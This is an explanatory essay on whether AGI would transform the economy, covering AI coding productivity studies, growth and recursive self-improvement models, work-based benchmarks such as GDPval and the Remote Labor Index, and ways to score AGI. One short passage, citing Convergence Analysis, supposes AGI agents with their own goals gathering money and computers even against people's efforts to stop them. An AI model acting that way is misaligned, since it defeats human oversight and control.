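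Commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, rose by about 40% among developers using AI that completes their code as they type. The increase reached 140% with the addition of agents that edit code alongside the developer, and 180% with the further addition of agents that work independently. But the gains were much smaller at later stages of production.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
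|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the continued need for people to review changes and decide what to release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In four app marketplaces, they also found moderately more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may take time to find good ones, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

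The study by Demirer and colleagues was not randomised, so developers may have adopted an AI tool just as they began a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI. But they could measure software quality only indirectly, and they couldn't see most of the software that companies write for their own use. If AI mainly helps companies improve existing internal systems, counting releases would miss much of the benefit. A smaller randomised trial, which they cite, found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, though it used tools from early 2025.

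In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the summary of the data they released in 2026, AI use raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. Much of what AI wrote probably replaced code people would have written anyway, so the share of work AI does is a poor guide to how much extra work gets done.

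Evidence from other businesses is less detailed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small effects, and their forecasts could easily be wrong. Still, they would probably notice if AI were changing the economy as much as an industrial revolution.

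AI companies' sales suggest faster change. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, that these companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable outlier. But revenue measures how much customers spend on AI, not how much more they produce with it. A bank might buy AI for every employee because it expects benefits in five years or because its competitors have done so. Revenue could also understate AI's value. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people said how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and their answers imply benefits far larger than what the companies earn.

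The evidence shows that AI can become much better and more widely used before output changes much, but not that output will keep lagging. Today's AI still leaves many tasks to people, and in the bottleneck arithmetic the largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks.

### Could AGI remove its own bottlenecks?

An AGI might be able to fix every weakness described above by doing research. It could find ways to make AI cheaper and more reliable, and design robots for the tasks that still need human hands. If this is right, a capable but useless AGI would not stay useless for long.

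In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined how such a process could lead to explosive growth, as did Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 review. They start from the fact that doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. Better ideas raise output further, and everyone can use the same idea at once. For much of history, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth gradually accelerated. This stopped when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restart the process because a company can use its profits to build more AI workers, which it can't do with people.

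A simple model shows why growth would accelerate. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output equals A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including AI, and A is what each unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year, the rates Jones and Tonetti use, K grows at a rate of 0.2A − 0.05. They start with a stock of machines worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 0.4 and growth is 3% a year. If research doubles A, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. But in an economy that still needs human workers, adding more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to work with them.

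Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if machines eventually did everything, but disagree about how soon machines will take over the last tasks. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and teaching a kindergarten class. Past innovations give some support for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts Jones's observation that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen in proportion.

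Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, but even in this fast version the explosion takes more than thirty years.

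These dates rest on poor data, so the forecast of when weak links will disappear is much less secure than the logic of weak links. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past, a method they call a "heroic measurement". For private business, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

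Others accept the logic but expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, largely because it also predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. Showing that an AI is generally intelligent would settle only part of this disagreement, because it would make office work a much less likely bottleneck but would prove little about whether wiring or dementia care would remain one.

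Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the speed of AI's effects depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can adapt, and that they often adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A regulator won't approve a drug trial in a day, and a hospital won't redesign its wards, just because AI has improved. This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model internally the day it finishes training it. The company doesn't have to find customers or get a licence first, and it can reorganise its own teams.

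### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

AI research is therefore where the argument from automated research is most likely to hold early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work. It also says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

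Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the process could sustain itself. In their model, AI researchers find better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and the more capable AI helps them find still better ones. But each discovery may also make the next one harder. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same, progress accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to overcome this added difficulty.

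They measure the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers, and the feedback sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The first number is the rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have been tripling each year, so this ratio is 1. The second is how much algorithmic progress raises AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They put this at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The third is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each point must raise productivity by at least about 15%.

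The best evidence on that last number is a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The calculation had no exact score for the model they were using, so Cunningham and colleagues compare two other Anthropic models, released in February 2025 and in 2026, which are 16 points apart. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true number even lower.

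Several inputs could change this result. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may help much more than the earlier ones.

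The estimate is some evidence that AI progress does not yet reinforce itself strongly enough to sustain an acceleration, but it can't show how close that point is. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Computing power could also become a bottleneck. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers with nowhere to run experiments might not discover much more than a thousand would. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The evidence from programming is also a reason for caution. Anthropic reports that its engineers now add about eight times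 as much code per day as they did in 2024, but Demirer and colleagues found that developers could write 17 times as much code and release only 30% more software.

Even self-sustaining progress might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. A company can check within hours whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but it may need years to learn whether a new way of running a school works. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming while improving much more slowly at everything else. But a very good narrow system might discover how to make AI learn new tasks quickly, and its progress would then spread to other areas.

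### What else has to be true

Whether AGI implies transformative AI depends on how each is defined. If AGI means AI that can do most jobs as cheaply as people, it almost automatically meets Karnofsky's jobs condition and counts as transformative under his detailed definition, even if nobody uses it.

His rough definition of transformative AI requires an actual revolution, so AGI meets it only if other conditions hold. A system that matches typical adults on mental tests depends most on these conditions. It must be cheap and reliable enough to use, people must be allowed and willing to use it, and physical work must not slow everything else down.

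OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, but "most economically valuable work" could mean 51% of it. In the fixed-proportions example, making 51% of tasks free would roughly double output, whereas by Muehlhauser's figures, GDP per person rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. AGI in the charter's sense would bring a change on that scale only if AI kept taking over the remaining work or if the economy came to require much less of that work.

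If AGI means AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, it could start improving itself before most businesses had adopted it. Whether this leads to transformative AI depends on whether each improvement helps enough with the next to keep the process going, whether there is enough computing power for experiments, and whether progress spreads from algorithms to other kinds of work, including physical work.

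If AI could do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people can, it would face the fewest obstacles to becoming transformative. The main ones left would be laws, shortages of energy and materials, and people's preference for human teachers or athletes. These could still greatly limit its effects. For example, a government could ban the machines, or voters could insist on human doctors.

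All these cases assume that people decide whether to use the AI. Convergence Analysis argues that adoption is the wrong way to think about AGI agents that have goals of their own, because the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. Such an agent might act without a licence or a customer. To be transformative, it would need a goal that involves changing the world on a large scale, and the ability to get the money, computers and other resources to pursue it even if people tried to stop it.

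## Choosing the tasks and the humans to compare with

Testing AI against people requires choosing the tasks and the people, and either choice can determine the result. An AI that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most commercial lawyers could pass or fail depending on which group it is compared with, and a test without contract drafting would not measure this skill.

### What counts as economically valuable work

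The "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and these can give different answers.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical work, such as cleaning and repairs, and earn 20,000 a year each. The other 40 do desk work and earn 60,000 each, so they receive 2.4 million of the 3.6 million paid in wages. An AI that can do all the desk work and nothing else can do 40% of the jobs, which account for 67% of wages. If "most" means more than half, this AI can do most of the work when work is measured by wages, but not when it is measured by jobs.

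Now suppose competition from the AI pushes desk wages down to 10,000. Desk workers then earn 400,000 of the 1.6 million total in wages, so the AI covers only 25% of wages. If thirty of them move into physical services at 20,000 a year, the share of jobs the AI covers falls too.

| Situation | Share of jobs the AI can do | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Desk workers earn 60,000 | 40% | 67% |
| Desk workers earn 30,000 | 40% | 50% |
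| Desk workers earn 10,000 | 40% | 25% |
| Thirty desk workers have also changed jobs | 10% | 5% |

The AI has the same abilities in every row. An examiner who used current wages would call it AGI in the first row but no longer in the third, because the AI had lowered the price of the work it was good at.

A higher minimum wage for cleaners would also reduce the desk AI's share. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on things like regulation, institutions and "what societies choose to reward". She also objected that the charter favours productivity over care and ethical judgement. A measure based on wages does count the care that nursing homes pay for, but it gives no weight to the same work when a woman does it unpaid for her father at home.

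### Fixing the basket

Fixing the year in the example, as Karnofsky did with 2016, would mean always using the first row, so the desk AI would still cover 67% of wages in later years. Statisticians similarly measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month.

The disadvantage is that the basket becomes outdated. It keeps some tasks that people no longer do, which is fairly harmless, but it also leaves out new jobs. People who lose work to a machine tend to look for work the machine can't do, so the missing jobs may be the ones that would best reveal the AI's limits. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs. They think, however, that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without having overfitted to it, would probably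 also have the general skills to do new jobs. That is plausible, but a test made only of old jobs can't confirm it.

Freelance work may already be changing in this way. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills.

Fixing the year also doesn't answer Johnson's objection, because wages in 2016 depended on the laws and institutions of that year. And developers have more time to train their systems on a basket that never changes. An examiner could reduce these problems by drawing up a new basket every few years and testing the same AI on both the old and the new. If it did much worse on the new basket, that would suggest its skills were less general than they had seemed.

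### Two tests built from paid work

Two tests published in 2025 turned paid work into a benchmark and got very different results.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within these sectors, it selected the occupations with the highest total wages, using figures from May 2024, and kept only those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. Workers in the 44 remaining occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of its total wages, for a total of 1,320.

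A typical task is to produce a single piece of work, such as a price quotation for a medical equipment customer or a report on an insurance claim, and takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work by the AI and the professional, and decided which was better or called it a tie. At the test's launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the best score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), which *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes to GPT-5.2 Pro.

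Later models are harder to place on this scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version that ranks models against one another. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of their contests. Astra also took far fewer turns per task, 24 compared with 45, so it may have done less work on each one.

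The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations to advertise a set of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

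Three evaluators judge whether the AI's work on each project satisfies the client's brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The majority decides. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

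| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with expert grading for 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What passes | Work that an expert prefers to the professional's or rates as equal | Work that matches the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest result | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

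GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so differences between AI models don't explain the gap.

There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that GDPval was graded leniently. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict, at nearly half of all ratings, was "acceptable but subpar", so GDPval counts a lot of usable work as a loss. The AI didn't face weaker human competition on GDPval either. The professionals had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts General Hospital, and at median American wages their tasks are worth about $54 an hour. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $23 an hour. These prices aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from wage statistics and the other from freelancers, but AI clearly did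 better at the work that pays more.

Task length may matter more, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, AI wins most often at tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that the pass rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed, so project length doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores on that benchmark.

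The best explanation is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and end in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, architecture, animation and sound, partly because its evaluators must be able to judge the result by looking or listening. The few projects AI completed at launch support this explanation. They included writing reports and coding interactive charts, which resemble GDPval tasks, along with some audio editing and logos. Mazeika and colleagues also observed that agents often failed to check and correct their own visual work.

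Whole projects also give an AI more ways to fail. About 36% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. An agent that makes a good model of the earbuds but only three of the five animations hasn't finished the job, though it would get credit for four of the six items if each were graded separately.

The harness accounts for some of the progress since launch. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest agents get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises the work before they submit it. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more software and a longer time limit and scored only 4%, so better models must have contributed to the later rise, though the second AI probably helped too.

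Counting projects also gives a different result from counting money, as in the 100-worker economy. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. For this reason Mazeika and colleagues also report "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed bundle of projects. If a bundle contains a $200 project that AI can do for $20 and an $800 project that it can't do, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $820, and autoflation is 18%. Autoflation includes the AI's cost, which the automation rate leaves out. This could matter, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and half of the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them.

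GDPval's win rate likewise doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the AI once and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the AI takes, R is the time to review its work, w is the win rate and H is the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, but with a win rate of 39% the whole process took 360 minutes, just 12% faster than working without AI. The AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, or about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. With the same times, a win rate of 74% would make the work almost twice as fast. None of these figures include the harm from a disastrous mistake, and experts rated about 3% of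 GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

Both tests leave out a lot of what people do at work. GDPval excludes tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on a lot of unwritten knowledge. It also gives the AI full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that depends on a client or a team. Brand and Burnham therefore expect jobs to continue to exist even if AI scores highly, with workers delegating more tasks to AI and spending more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

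GDPval's tasks are also already becoming outdated. About 5% of them involve work that was about the future when experts wrote them, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An AI that can look up what happened has an advantage the original professional didn't have.

### Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to combine the choice of tasks with the choice of humans is the matrix in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023). The rows rank how well a system performs, mostly by comparison with skilled adults. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

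| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
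| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with skilled adults, meaning people who have the relevant skill, because including everyone else could inflate its rating. Suppose 5% of the adults in a country can translate Portuguese. An AI that translates it badly would still do better than the 95% who can't, which would put it at the Expert level if the comparison were with all adults. Among the adults who can translate Portuguese, it might rank last.

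The matrix also lets us describe progress without picking a single moment when AI becomes AGI. A system can become more general without becoming better at any one task, or the other way round. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that both scales are continuous, so any threshold of generality for AGI is ultimately arbitrary. He thinks the human level is a natural threshold, because an AI that can do nearly everything a person can might act as an independent worker, while one with narrower abilities would remain a tool.

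To receive a level's title, a system must reach that level at most tasks. This makes the matrix hard to apply, because Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills, but don't list them. An AI that did 55 of 100 tasks at the Competent level and failed the rest would be a Competent AGI. If an examiner removed ten of those 55 tasks because they were too similar to others, the AI would pass 45 out of 90 and lose the title.

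The AI in this example can also fail 45 tasks completely, however basic they are. Todd, writing before Astra's release, listed several things at which AI was still worse than almost all humans, including managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. Whether such a weakness prevents a system from being Competent depends on how many of the tasks involve it. If only three of the 100 tasks last longer than a day, the AI can fail all three with little effect on its score, even though many jobs require the ability to manage longer tasks.

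### Which humans?

Examiners have four main groups of people to choose from, and each one suits a different purpose.

The median adult is the easiest standard to beat at specialist work but can be hard to beat at everyday tasks. Most adults can't write a working computer program, so a system beats them by writing almost any program that works. But most adults can find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Comparing a system with the median adult helps show whether it has the abilities most people share. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had such abilities in mind when he told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

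A well-educated adult is a somewhat higher standard. A 2025 battery of ten cognitive abilities uses it, and DeepMind's 2026 proposal comes close by requiring an upper secondary education. The extra schooling raises the standard on tests of reading and mathematics but has little effect on tests of recognising faces or remembering where one left one's keys.

Skilled workers are the natural comparison for anyone interested in jobs. Todd argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire people at random. But skilled workers also vary a lot. METR sets its standard at expert level and includes complex projects that last for months, far longer than the average project in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index.

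The highest standard is the best specialist in each field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a version of it to define "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a good standard for asking whether AI could do things beyond any existing team of people. But it is a strange definition of "human-level", because no human, not even a Nobel laureate, is a top expert in every field.

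Lower standards have a milder version of the same problem. If ten skills were unrelated to one another, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median at all ten, and only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth at all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true proportions are higher, but someone who is above average at everything is still unusual. A system that matches the median on every task therefore has much more even abilities than a typical person. Requiring this only for most tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, is closer to how people are, but it allows the large gaps described above.

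The comparison also depends on people's working conditions. A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the time and tools available, since a mathematician with specialised software can do far more than one with a pencil. To account for this, an examiner can give people the tools they would normally use at work and report which ones they had. Measures that don't use human norms, such as scores for how efficiently a system learns, don't need a comparison group, but they can't show that an AI has reached a human level.

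### Leaving out physical tasks

Morris and colleagues think that being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. METR limits its definition to non-physical work. Not requiring physical tasks makes sense because a lawyer who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent than before, and a test that required an AI to lay bricks would largely measure the quality of its motors and sensors. Physical tests are also expensive and hard to run thousands of times.

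The argument works less well for definitions based on the economy. The charter refers to "work" without limiting it to desk work, and Gubrud's original definition of AGI included industrial and military operations. In the 100-worker economy, leaving out physical services would remove 60 of the 100 jobs from the test. The desk AI's coverage would then rise from 67% of wages to 100%, even though it fails the full test when measured by the number of jobs.

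The boundary between digital and physical work is also unclear. An electrician working out why a fuse keeps blowing has to reason from symptoms to causes, much as a programmer does, and then replace a cable behind a wall. GDPval's 60% rule classifies whole occupations, so a job can count as digital even if 40% of its tasks, weighted by frequency and importance, are physical. An AI could do all the digital tasks in such a job perfectly and still be unable to replace the person.

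A test could separate mental from physical ability by having the AI direct an untrained person with ordinary dexterity. If the person could fix the fuse by following its instructions, this would show that the AI has the electrician's knowledge, though not that it can do the electrician's job. That would be enough for a definition of AGI based on mental ability, but not for the charter's definition, because the customer would still have to pay someone to do the work.

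### Every task or every occupation?

Experts give very different answers depending on whether a question is about tasks or occupations. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. They gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

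Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible and told respondents to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. The forecast date for occupations was also later than the date for tasks, when it should have been the same or earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Respondents may have taken "every task" to mean a list of short, separate assignments like those in GDPval, and "every occupation" to mean jobs like headteacher or surgeon, with all their planning, responsibility and unexpected problems. Someone who thinks of tasks this way could reasonably expect AI to do all of them long before it can run a school. But coordinating the assignments is also a task, and the question about tasks was supposed to include it.

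At thresholds below 100%, the share of tasks AI can do can differ from the share of occupations it can do. Suppose each occupation consists of 20 tasks and AI can do a random 95% of all tasks. It can then do every task in only about 36% of occupations, since 0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36. At 100% the two shares are equal, which is why the survey results are so hard to reconcile.

AI Impacts' 2026 publication gives 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that AI can do all tasks, five years earlier than the 2023 survey's date. Replacing "task" with "occupation" in the 2023 survey moved the date by almost 70 years, yet news about AI forecasts tends to focus on changes of around five years. A forecast of "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question the experts answered.

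## Combining many test scores into one verdict

People in very different jobs rely on many of the same mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and reading. AI researchers could test a system on these abilities directly instead of testing it on a sample of paid work. Psychologists have measured them in people for more than a century, so researchers can borrow both the tests and the list of abilities. They then have to decide how to combine a system's scores into one verdict when some are excellent and others are zero.

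### A map of human abilities

Suppose 1,000 people take three vocabulary tests and three tests of puzzles about unfamiliar shapes. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will usually do well on the other two, and is somewhat more likely than average to do well on the puzzles. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such correlations with a small number of underlying factors. Here it would probably find one factor for vocabulary and another for puzzles, and the two would be correlated.

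The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the strongest factor in a set of tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of many such studies into a three-level hierarchy of mental abilities. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one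 person at a time now follow CHC to some extent.

### A hundred points for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, 2025) turned this map into a scoring system for AI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The system tests ten abilities worth 10 points each, and an AI that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

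| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
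| Memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has smaller parts with their own points. In hearing, recognising speech is worth 4 points and speaking naturally is worth 3, while rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got 4 points for recognising speech, 2 for speaking naturally and none for the rest.

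GPT-5's zero for memory storage means that it had no appreciable ability to keep what it learned and use it days later. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 forgot the start of a conversation before the end. Developers can work around this limitation by putting a whole project's documents into the prompt, or by having the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that very long prompts are expensive and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

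The framework consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders could reach different totals.

Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which a typical person with a degree has not. A graduate who had forgotten calculus and had a poor ear for music would lose points, so GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% as intelligent as a graduate. Burnell and colleagues object that existing proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

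In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model, so the framework has not yet helped settle the claims about GPT-6 Astra.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

In a total score, 5 extra points in one ability make up for 5 missing points in any other. If GPT-5 had got full marks for speed, its total would have risen to 64, even though it still couldn't remember anything from one day to the next. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent.

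Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the total is calculated, using a family of averages called the generalised mean. If a system's scores are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

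((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, until only the lowest score matters. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

| Rule | p | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-5 | What can make up for a weakness |
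|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 50 | 50 | 57 | The same number of points in any other ability |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 30 | 0 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50 | 18 | 0 | Strengths help less, and nothing makes up for a zero |
| Minimum | −∞ | 50 | 10 | 0 | Nothing |

Fourati thinks the ordinary average is too generous and the minimum is too harsh, because it doesn't change when a system improves at everything except its worst ability. The coherence measure is a compromise that averages the generalised mean over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%.

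These figures depend on how the calculation treats a zero. Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to about 16%. GPT-5's coherence score would be about 22% without this adjustment, and about 36% if the smallest allowed score were 1%. A system could therefore gain 12 points or more by going from remembering nothing to remembering almost nothing, a change its users would hardly notice.

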